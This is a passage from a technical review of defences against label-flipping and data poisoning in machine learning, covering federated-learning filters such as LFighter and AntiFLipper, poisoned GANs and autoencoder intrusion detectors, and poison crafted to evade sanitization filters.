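| Split scores with k-means, keep the larger group | 64% | 70% | 87% |

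The fixed cutoff brought accuracy back to within about two points of its level without an attack. The other two rules did worse on MNIST, probably because they depend on which clients take part in a round. When the server picks 10 clients at random and 30 of the 100 are hostile, the hostile ones outnumber the honest ones in about 4% of rounds, or about four of the 100 rounds in the MNIST test. K-means then tends to keep the hostile group, and the median rule, which accepts half the models, accepts at least one hostile model. Flipped labels that get into the global model may also affect the next generator, since it learns from that model.

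A fixed cutoff doesn't depend on the majority, but someone has to choose it. Zafar and colleagues note that the right value may vary with the model and dataset, and a server without real test data has little to base the choice on. The method doesn't need trusted examples on the server, but the first global model must be reasonably good. They suggest training it on a few trusted clients, starting from a pretrained model, or using another defence in the early rounds.

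*Label noise analysis meets adversarial training* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2023) uses generative training to limit the damage from attacks instead of finding the attackers. The method exposes the clients' models to artificial label errors that resemble attacks, so that the models learn to tolerate them.

### Clustering the output layer

Flipped labels change some parts of an update much more than others. A classifier's output layer has one neuron for each class. During training, the error at the neuron for class i is

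δᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives class i, and yᵢ is 1 for the assigned class and 0 for the others. Suppose the model looks at a photo of a dog and gives "dog" a probability of 0.7, "cat" 0.2 and "horse" 0.1.

| Assigned label | Error at "dog" | Error at "cat" | Error at "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" (correct) | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| "cat" (flipped) | +0.7 | −0.8 | +0.1 |

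The flip reverses the errors at "dog" and "cat" but doesn't affect the error at "horse". Each output neuron's error determines how training changes its weights, so honest and hostile clients move the weights of the "dog" and "cat" neurons in opposite directions.

Jebreel and colleagues trained one client's model, which had about 11 million parameters, twice on CIFAR-10, once with correct labels and once with all the cats relabelled as dogs. The angle between the two complete updates was only 0.41 degrees, and their lengths were almost identical. The angle was 69 degrees for the output layer alone and 115 degrees for the "cat" and "dog" neurons. The client's honest and hostile updates would therefore be almost indistinguishable to a detector that uses the whole update.

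*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) had already used part of this signal. It reduced the changes to the attacked class's output neuron to two dimensions with principal component analysis, then plotted the clients to find the hostile ones. The server has to know which class is under attack, or try every class.

LFighter, the defence by Jebreel and colleagues, identifies the flipped classes itself. It adds up the size of the changes at each output neuron over all clients and picks the two neurons with the largest totals. K-means then splits the clients into two groups according to their changes at those neurons. The server scores each group by multiplying its share of the clients by its spread. To measure spread, it finds the widest angle between each client's changes and those of any other client in the group, then averages these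 angles. It treats the group with the lower score as hostile and excludes it. For example, if 12 clients have an average angle of 90 degrees and 8 have an average of 40 degrees, the scores are 54 and 16, so the server excludes the 8.

The score reflects the assumptions that attackers are a minority and that they resemble each other because they share a goal. If half of the clients are attackers, both groups are the same size and the score depends only on their spread. As written, the procedure always excludes one group, even when nobody is attacking. This does little harm if the remaining clients have similar data.

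If each client has examples of only one class, honest clients form many groups, so LFighter uses HDBSCAN, a clustering method that chooses the number of groups from the data. A client that has only 7s and labels them all "1" looks a lot like an honest client with real 1s. LFighter therefore looks for two groups whose largest changes are at the same output neuron and excludes the smaller one. This works only if the honest clients of the target class outnumber the attackers.

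Jebreel and colleagues tested LFighter on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and film reviews, with up to 50% hostile clients. The attackers relabelled 7s as 1s, dogs as cats, and positive reviews as negative. LFighter resisted the attack at every share of attackers they tried. With the CIFAR-10 data spread evenly over 20 clients, it excluded all the attackers even when they made up half the clients. With a somewhat uneven spread and 40% attackers, the standard deviation of LFighter's accuracy on dogs during training was 15% of the mean. The figure was 28% for plain averaging under the same attack and 14% for plain averaging with no attack.

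Clustering can also use compressed updates. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* describes a method by Erbil and Gursoy that reduces selected parameters to a short latent code, then clusters the codes, and detects up to 95% of malicious updates. *GShield* (2025) fits a Gaussian mixture to good updates from early "safe rounds", which play the same role as trusted data, and screens later updates against that mixture.

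### Honest clients that look like attackers

Hospitals, phones and companies rarely have the same mix of examples. A client with mostly cats will send an update unlike one from a client with mostly trucks, even if both are honest. According to the survey *Federated Learning in Edge Computing*, this is why defences that discard or dampen unusual updates do worse on uneven data. Another defence, FoolsGold, does the opposite and treats very similar clients as a coordinated attack. When Jebreel and colleagues tested it on evenly spread MNIST data, it penalised honest clients because their updates were so alike, and nearly every attack succeeded.

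Researchers usually control how unevenly each class is divided among the clients with a number, α. Lower values make the data more uneven. Some researchers treat α = 1 as moderately uneven, while Zafar and colleagues treat it as even. In their tests with α = 0.5, the fixed cutoff did as well as before against flipped labels, but the k-means rule fell from 64% to 10% accuracy on MNIST.

*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) retested LFighter on CIFAR-10 with the same model, number of clients and α = 1 as in its original test. With 40% hostile clients, LFighter found only 46% of them. With α = 0.1, it found 21% and wrongly excluded 28% of the honest clients. Unlike in the original test, each attacker swapped all ten labels in pairs, while LFighter looks for one source class and one target class. But LFighter found every attacker when the data was spread evenly, so the new attack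 can't fully explain the low detection rates.

AntiFLipper is an alternative that needs no generator, autoencoder or clustering. Each client tests the incoming global model on its own labelled examples and reports how many the model got right in each class. A client with flipped labels should report low accuracy, because the model's correct predictions count as mistakes. However, an honest client with many hard examples will also report low accuracy.

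The server therefore compares each client with what its mix of labels would predict:

r = a − Σ πₖAₖ

Here a is the client's reported accuracy, πₖ is the share of its examples labelled k, and Aₖ is the model's accuracy on class k, estimated from all the reports. Suppose the model gets 50% of cats and 90% of cars right. An honest client with 80% cats and 20% cars should report 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 58%, so its r is zero. If the client swaps the two labels, its data appears to be 80% cars and 20% cats, so the server calculates an expected accuracy of 82%. Its reported accuracy might be about 5%, which gives an r of −0.77.

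AntiFLipper also compares the direction of each client's output-layer change with the median change. It reduces the weight of suspicious clients over time and excludes those that collect six warnings, up to a limit of 40% of all clients. The results below are averages over three runs on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, 40% of them hostile except in the last row.

| Situation | Accuracy with no defence | Accuracy with AntiFLipper | Attackers excluded | Honest clients excluded |
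|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately uneven, all labels flipped | 44.2% | 72.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Moderately uneven, a quarter of labels flipped | 73.6% | 72.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Moderately uneven, all flipped, false reports | 44.2% | 72.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Very uneven, all labels flipped | 43.8% | 49.1% | 96% | 0% |
| Very uneven, all flipped, false reports | 43.8% | 43.1% | 4% | 6% |
| Very uneven, no attackers | 57.6% | 54.3% | – | 0% |

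In the first situation, FLTrust did best of six other methods, reaching 69.2%. It needs 100 clean examples on the server and gave no weight to 44% of the honest clients. AntiFLipper's server took 173 milliseconds per round, about the same as plain averaging, and each client's report was only 84 bytes. But the reports reveal how many examples of each class a client has, which some clients may want to keep private.

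The zeros in the last column are partly a result of the 40% limit. With 20 clients, AntiFLipper can exclude at most eight. There were eight attackers, so once it had excluded them all, it couldn't exclude any honest clients. With fewer attackers, it wrongly excluded up to 14% of the honest clients. The last row is better evidence, because the limit would have let AntiFLipper wrongly exclude eight honest clients and it excluded none.

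The second row shows that finding and excluding attackers isn't always worthwhile. The attack was so weak that losing the attackers' correctly labeled examples did more harm than keeping their mislabeled ones.

The reports matter most when the data is very uneven. In the first situation, the direction check did just as well by itself, reaching 72.2%. With very uneven data, the direction check alone found only 4% of the attackers, because the honest clients' updates already pointed in many different directions. Using the reported accuracies without adjusting for each client's mix was far worse. Even with no attackers, this excluded an average of 18.3 of the 20 honest clients, and accuracy fell to 16.3%. Rahman and colleagues saw exclusions cascade over successive rounds. Excluding clients with hard classes probably makes the model worse at those classes, so other clients that have them start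 to look suspicious too.

Adjusting for each client's mix of classes also lets dishonest clients hide. An attacker can train on flipped labels but report the model's accuracy on the original ones. If the data is moderately uneven, the direction check still catches the attacker. If the data is very uneven, a few clients may hold nearly all the examples of a class. If most of those clients are attackers, the server's estimate for that class comes largely from their own reports, so their accuracy looks normal. AntiFLipper found only 1 of 24 such attackers over the three runs. Rahman and colleagues suggest comparing each client's report with an estimate that leaves that report out, but they haven't tested this.

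### When the clients train the GAN

Clients can also train a GAN together, which could give the server realistic test images without collecting anyone's data, but Shah and Ghosh show how flipped labels can corrupt it. In their CIFAR-10 test, hostile clients relabelled their cat images as dogs, and in one version they also gave those images five times the normal weight in training. The server averaged all the updates and had no defence.

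They estimate the share of the generator's "dogs" that will follow the distribution of cats as

β = αprΠₛ / (Πₜ + αprΠₛ)

In this formula, α is the share of hostile clients, p is the share of their cats that they relabel, and r is the extra weight. Πₛ and Πₜ are the shares of cats and dogs in the data. If 5 of 50 clients are hostile, they relabel all their cats, the extra weight is 5, and the two classes are equally common, then β is 0.5/1.5, or one third.

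At that level, the Fréchet inception distance for generated dogs rose from 58.4 to 84.1 (higher means less like the real images). Across all classes, it rose only from 52.6 to 52.9. A server that monitored only overall image quality would detect almost no change, even though the generated dogs would be a poor basis for checking labels.

Shah and Ghosh argue that the attack is hard to detect even within the target class, because the difference from real dogs should grow only with β², which is very slow at first. Their measurements don't fit this well. With ordinary weights and 5 hostile clients, the measured difference on CIFAR-10 jumped from 0.5 to 54.3, and with 10 hostile clients it was 32.8. Checking each class separately may therefore reveal the attack earlier than they predict, but the server would need real, correctly labelled images of every class for comparison.

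### Letting each client's trees vote

The server can also skip detection and let the clients' models vote. *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three clients that detected network attacks. Each client trained a random forest of 100 decision trees on its own traffic records, and the server combined all 300 trees into one forest that decided by majority vote. One client flipped up to 60% of its labels.

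The combined forest's accuracy was at least 99.94% at every level of flipping. Vote counting explains this, as it does for partition ensembles, with each client as one part. Even if all 100 of the hostile client's trees are wrong, the forest is right whenever at least 151 of the 200 honest trees are right. Nearly all the honest trees were apparently right on this easy task.

The accuracy of the hostile client's own trees fell from 99.96% to 99.82% with 20% of its labels flipped, 97.65% with 40% and 84.33% with 60%. Muallem and colleagues suggest using this drop to identify the attacker, but the server would need a labelled test set, and the drop at 20% is so small that a mild attack would be hard to spot. The figure for 60% is surprisingly high. If a client flips a random 60% of its labels in a two-class problem, most labels of both classes are wrong, and a forest that learns them should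 be wrong most of the time. Perhaps the flips were not as random as described.

These results come from a single simulation. Muallem and colleagues didn't test ordinary averaging of model parameters, where they expect one hostile client to do measurable damage. Voting also stops helping once the attackers have the majority. With two hostile clients out of three, they would control 200 of the 300 trees.

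## What happens when the detector is poisoned or the attacker knows it?

A detector that trains on poisoned data may learn to treat the poison as normal, and an attacker who knows how a detector works may choose poison it will accept. Training the detector on trusted data prevents the first problem, but attackers have still found poison that gets past such detectors.

Most tests of poisoned detectors come from network security. An intrusion detector usually trains on traffic the defender believes is normal, so an attack record left in that data has the same effect as an attack labelled "normal". The class-wise autoencoders of Marks and colleagues have the same weakness when they train on flipped labels.

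### Why an autoencoder learns rare samples too

Training an autoencoder reduces the total reconstruction error over all samples. Suppose there are 950 normal records and 50 attacks, each starting with an error of 1. The attacks contribute only 5% of the total error, so training reduces the total fastest by learning what the normal records have in common. *What Drives the Inlier-Memorization Effect?* (2026) gives this explanation for why deep unsupervised models fit common samples before rare ones.

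Once the error of each normal record has fallen to 0.01, the normal records contribute 9.5 to the total error. If the attacks still have errors near 1, they contribute about 50, or 84%. Learning the attacks is then the quickest way to reduce the total, and an autoencoder with enough parameters can do it. After that, it reconstructs attacks well and no longer flags them.

Razmi and Xiong's early stopping relies on the same delay. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) uses the delay to clean the data before any detector trains on it. The method trains an autoencoder for only ten iterations and measures the cosine similarity between each sample and its reconstruction after each iteration. A sample's suspicion score is the standard deviation of the changes in similarity from one iteration to the next. The score is 0 if the similarity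 rises by 0.05 every time, but 0.15 if it reaches the same total by alternately gaining 0.20 and losing 0.10. An isolation forest then flags unusual scores, and the defender deletes those samples.

Across eight detectors and ten datasets, this cleaning raised the F1-score by 11.2% on average and kept at least 90% of the normal samples. It doesn't require trusted data or an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. But it deletes samples even from datasets with no poison, and Masakuna and colleagues found that it didn't work well on heavily contaminated data.

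The score ignores labels, so a defender looking for flipped labels would have to run the method separately on each class. Flipped samples may not be rare within a class. Dey and Islam's dog-to-cat attack flipped 3% of all labels, but more than a fifth of the images labelled "cat" were dogs.

### Autoencoders on contaminated network traffic

Madani and Vlajic (2018), in *Robustness of Deep Autoencoders in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination*, studied a detector that keeps retraining on traffic it has classified. Every attack it misses can enter its next training set as normal traffic. Suppose attacks make up 10% of traffic, and the detector misses 10% of them and wrongly flags 5% of normal traffic. About 1.2% of the traffic it accepts will be attacks. If training on those attacks raises the share it misses to 30%, attacks will make up about 3.4% of the next batch it accepts.

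On the NSL-KDD dataset of simulated network traffic, the autoencoder was over 15% more accurate than a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA), and its performance was more stable under contamination. Its training set stayed just under 2% contaminated. That level was a result of the test, not one Madani and Vlajic set, so the experiment doesn't show how the autoencoder would cope with more poison. The attacks came from a standard dataset, so nobody had tailored them to the detector.

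In *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022) added random attack records to the normal training data of six detectors, in controlled amounts of up to 12%. An attacker could do this without knowing anything about the detector. The table shows average F1-scores over 20 runs with clean training data and with 12% contamination.

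| Detector | Built from | KDDCUP | NSL-KDD | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | Autoencoder | 93.8 → 69.9 | 94.1 → 81.1 | 63.0 → 42.0 |
| DAGMM | Autoencoder and Gaussian mixture | 93.8 → 40.7 | 86.0 → 77.7 | 41.7 → 15.9 |
| DUAD | Autoencoder and clustering | 96.6 → 88.0 | 91.7 → 91.5 | 67.5 → 43.7 |
| ALAD | GAN | 94.7 → 82.6 | 89.4 → 83.7 | 49.5 → 35.0 |
| DSEBM | Energy-based model | 96.7 → 92.5 | 93.4 → 78.5 | 32.9 → 31.8 |
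| NeuTraLAD | Contrastive learning | 93.7 → 81.7 | 94.4 → 82.1 | 61.7 → 24.8 |

Combining methods helped DUAD but hurt DAGMM. DUAD repeatedly clusters its training data and keeps only the tightest clusters, so the contamination did not affect it on NSL-KDD. DAGMM fits a Gaussian mixture to the contaminated data and cannot set outliers aside, and it lost more than half its score on KDDCUP. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the most recent of the three datasets, some attacks look much like normal traffic, and DUAD's clustering could no longer separate them.

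The real losses might be larger. Nkashama and colleagues chose each detector's threshold with labelled test data, which a defender may not have.

An attacker who wants to hide only one type of attack needs far less poisoned data. When botnet traffic made up 1% of the training data, the plain autoencoder could no longer detect any of it, although its overall F1-score fell only from 63% to 53%. *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (2024) proposes constraining the autoencoder's latent code to reduce such losses.

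### A newer test favours PCA

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, including Madani, reached the opposite conclusion about autoencoders and PCA in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026). They tested 11 detectors on sensor data from a water treatment plant, adding attack records equal to 1% to 10% of the normal training data. Their attacker knew which features the detectors used and, in general terms, how the system worked. The defender set every threshold with clean, labelled data.

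| Detector | F1, clean training data | F1, worst contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| PCA | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| One-class SVM | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Autoencoder for sequences | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 0.22 |

About 12% of the records were attacks, so flagging every record would score 0.22. At worst, the two detectors at the bottom of the table were no better than that. (The nearest-neighbour detector here measures how far a record is from its neighbours. It doesn't compare labels, as the rule of Paudice and colleagues does.)

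The results may have reversed because the two tests introduced poison differently. In the 2018 test, a detector that missed more attacks also received more poison, so the PCA detector's instability could partly reflect its lower accuracy. Ozbek and colleagues gave every detector the same amount of poison.

Ozbek and colleagues' design may also exaggerate the damage to the nearest-neighbour detector. They split most of the data at random, so an attack record in the training set may be a near-copy of one in the test set that was recorded moments later. Five such near-copies are enough to make the test record look normal. PCA summarises the whole dataset, and a few percent of ordinary attack records hardly change the summary. Poison designed to shift PCA's main directions could do more harm, but the study didn't test any.

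### Poisoning a GAN's training data

Rudavskyy and Miri (2022), in *Resilience of GANs against Adversarial Attacks*, tested how easily an attacker can corrupt a GAN. They replaced 10% or 20% of the training images with images altered to mislead the discriminator, and left the labels unchanged. The attacker knew the GAN's architecture and training settings but not its weights. They used four types of GAN, two datasets (MNIST and Fashion-MNIST) and two kinds of poison, and repeated each experiment 50 times.

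An attack counted as successful only if the GAN's images were clearly worse than those of both a clean GAN and a GAN trained on crude images without the malicious alterations. By this standard, 13 of the 32 combinations succeeded. Eight were against the Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, which was vulnerable in every setting. Four were against an auxiliary-classifier GAN, where one setting worked on both datasets. One was against the basic Wasserstein GAN, and none were against the plain conditional GAN.

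De-Pois uses the most vulnerable type for its critic, but an attacker would first have to get poison into the trusted data. Rudavskyy and Miri measured the quality of generated images, so their results don't show how much worse a poisoned discriminator would be at detecting poison. Thekumparampil and colleagues found that a standard conditional GAN reproduced the label errors in its training data, which is more relevant to flipped labels.

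Rudavskyy and Miri then used a clean GAN to filter the poisoned data, accepting the loss of 20% to 30% of the dataset. They estimated that only attacks on the gradient-penalty GAN with Fashion-MNIST would still succeed. They extrapolated this from the number of poisoned images the filter missed, without retraining the GANs on the filtered data.

### Poison that a detector accepts

Even a detector with a clean training set can fail if the attacker designs the poison around it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five common filters, each of which deleted the most suspicious 5% of every class. The filters scored a sample by:

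- its distance from the centre of its class
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class centres
- its loss under a model trained on all the data
- how far it lies outside the main directions of variation in the data
- its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour.

The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure, and added poisoned samples equal to 3% of the clean data, or about 124 emails for the spam classifier. The spam classifier's error rate rose from 3% to 24% despite the defender's filters, and a film review classifier's error rate rose from 12% to 29%. Older attacks, which were not designed to evade defences, failed against the same filters.

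The filters failed partly because poisoned samples with other poisoned samples close by didn't look isolated, and a model that fit one tended to fit them all, which kept their losses low. Koh and colleagues conclude that anomaly detectors are better suited to independent errors than to coordinated ones. Ramirez and colleagues object that the attack depends heavily on knowing both the training and the test data. Koh and colleagues grant that a real attacker might know less, but argue that a defence should withstand even an attacker who knows both.

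An attacker who can only flip labels can't add samples of their own choosing. But two of the five filters, those based on the main directions of variation and on the distance to neighbours, ignore the label when they score a sample. To get past the other three, the attacker has to find existing samples that still fit in under the wrong label.

Checking more neighbours makes it harder for poisoned samples to support one another. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) tested a neighbour vote against altered images with unchanged labels. The vote caught all the poison once it included about twice as many neighbours as there were poisoned samples. It is likely to fail if the poisoned samples outnumber the real members of the class around them. It also works less well when the image under attack doesn't belong to any class in the training set. Stopping the attack completely then took more than 150 neighbours,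 and 45 of the roughly 70 samples it discarded were clean.

### GAN-made poison against autoencoders and clustering

An attacker can also use a GAN to make the poison. In *DeepPoison*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021; not the De-Pois team) trained one to blend features of one class into images of another, such as features of a 9 into images of a 4. Their attacker had the complete dataset and a network for extracting its features.

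They tested the poisoned images against an autoencoder on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and against clustering on two sets of face photos. With 7% of the data poisoned and no defence, the attack succeeded up to 91.74% of the time on the faces. Neither defence reduced its success steeply, and Ramirez and colleagues put the largest drop at around 10%. The same defences stopped cruder attacks that added a visible patch, a watermark or a pair of glasses. The autoencoder couldn't rebuild the patches, and faces with the same added glasses clustered together.

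This is evidence against relying on reconstruction error or unlabelled clusters to find subtle changes to images, but only indirect evidence about flipped labels. The paper also measures how often the attack worked, not how many poisoned images each defence caught. Its significance tests are unhelpful because the paper wrongly interprets p-values above 0.05 as support for the attack's superiority.

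### Does hiding the poison make it less harmful?

Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues measured the trade-off between stealth and damage in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019). Their generator is trained both to fool a discriminator and to raise a classifier's error. A setting α controls the balance, from only doing damage at α = 0 to only making realistic images at α = 1. The attacker knew the training data, features and classifier.

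The task was to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. The poisoned images all had the label "5", though some looked more like 3s. At α = 0.1, replacing 40% of the training data with poisoned images raised the error from 2.5% to more than 12%. Higher values of α did less damage.

The defender had 500 trusted images of each digit and used them to train an outlier detector for each class, set to reject about 5% of genuine images. For every α of 0.1 or more, the detectors rejected a smaller share of the poisoned images than of the genuine ones, so deleting images at random would have worked better. There was a trade-off, but it didn't protect this defender, because poisoned images got past the filter even at the most damaging of these settings.

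Ramirez and colleagues report that, without a defence, the GAN's poison did less damage than plain label flips. Muñoz-González and colleagues say only that they would expect this. They considered the comparison unfair to their attack, so they compared it instead with flips chosen to be hard to detect, which relabelled the images closest to the average of the other class. The GAN's poison did more damage than those flips.

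This suggests that hiding is harder for an attacker who can change only labels. An attacker with a GAN can make any number of images that fall between a 3 and a 5, but one who only flips labels depends on the ambiguous images already in the dataset. For every pair of classes that Dey and Islam attacked, the attack flipped far more images than could pass unnoticed under the wrong label.

How much damage an attacker must give up to avoid detection still depends on the data and the attacker's goal. In tests by Paudice and colleagues, the most harmful flips were easy to spot. But flips where the two classes overlap did great damage in malware tests by Taheri and colleagues, and Dey and Islam's attacker lost little by avoiding detection. Avoiding detection therefore limits an attacker most when the classes are easy to tell apart and the goal is to lower overall accuracy.

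### What a defender can still do

Trusted data is most useful for training the detector itself. Ozbek and colleagues used clean data to set the thresholds, but this didn't fix detectors that had already learned from contaminated data. Training on trusted data avoids that problem, but it doesn't stop an attacker who designs poison to look like the trusted examples. The detectors in the 3-versus-5 test had trusted data and still missed the poison, and De-Pois failed against an attacker who knew how it worked.

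A defender can also combine detectors that fail in different ways. Ozbek and colleagues didn't test combinations, but their results indicate which ones might work. Nearest neighbours, the local outlier factor and a third method based on angles between neighbouring points each lost more than 0.64 of F1 in their worst case. A vote among those three would probably have done badly too, because they all depend on a record's immediate surroundings. PCA and the isolation forest use broader patterns and their scores barely changed, so they would be better candidates for a combination. Even so, a mix of simple detectors may not stop an informed attacker, since the attacks of Koh and colleagues worked against each of five quite different filters.

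The 2026 tests leave this question open. Neither Ozbek and colleagues nor Masakuna and colleagues included an attacker who designs poison to evade a particular defence. Dey and Islam did, but they tested only two related scores on one pair of classes.

Partition ensembles avoid the problem because they have no filter to evade. Their guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, but it covers at most about 1% of the labels. Adding a detector that uses the whole dataset could weaken the guarantee, as assigning examples by risk does, because one flipped label might then affect several votes. Running a separate detector inside each part would preserve the guarantee, but each detector might have only 50 labels to train on.
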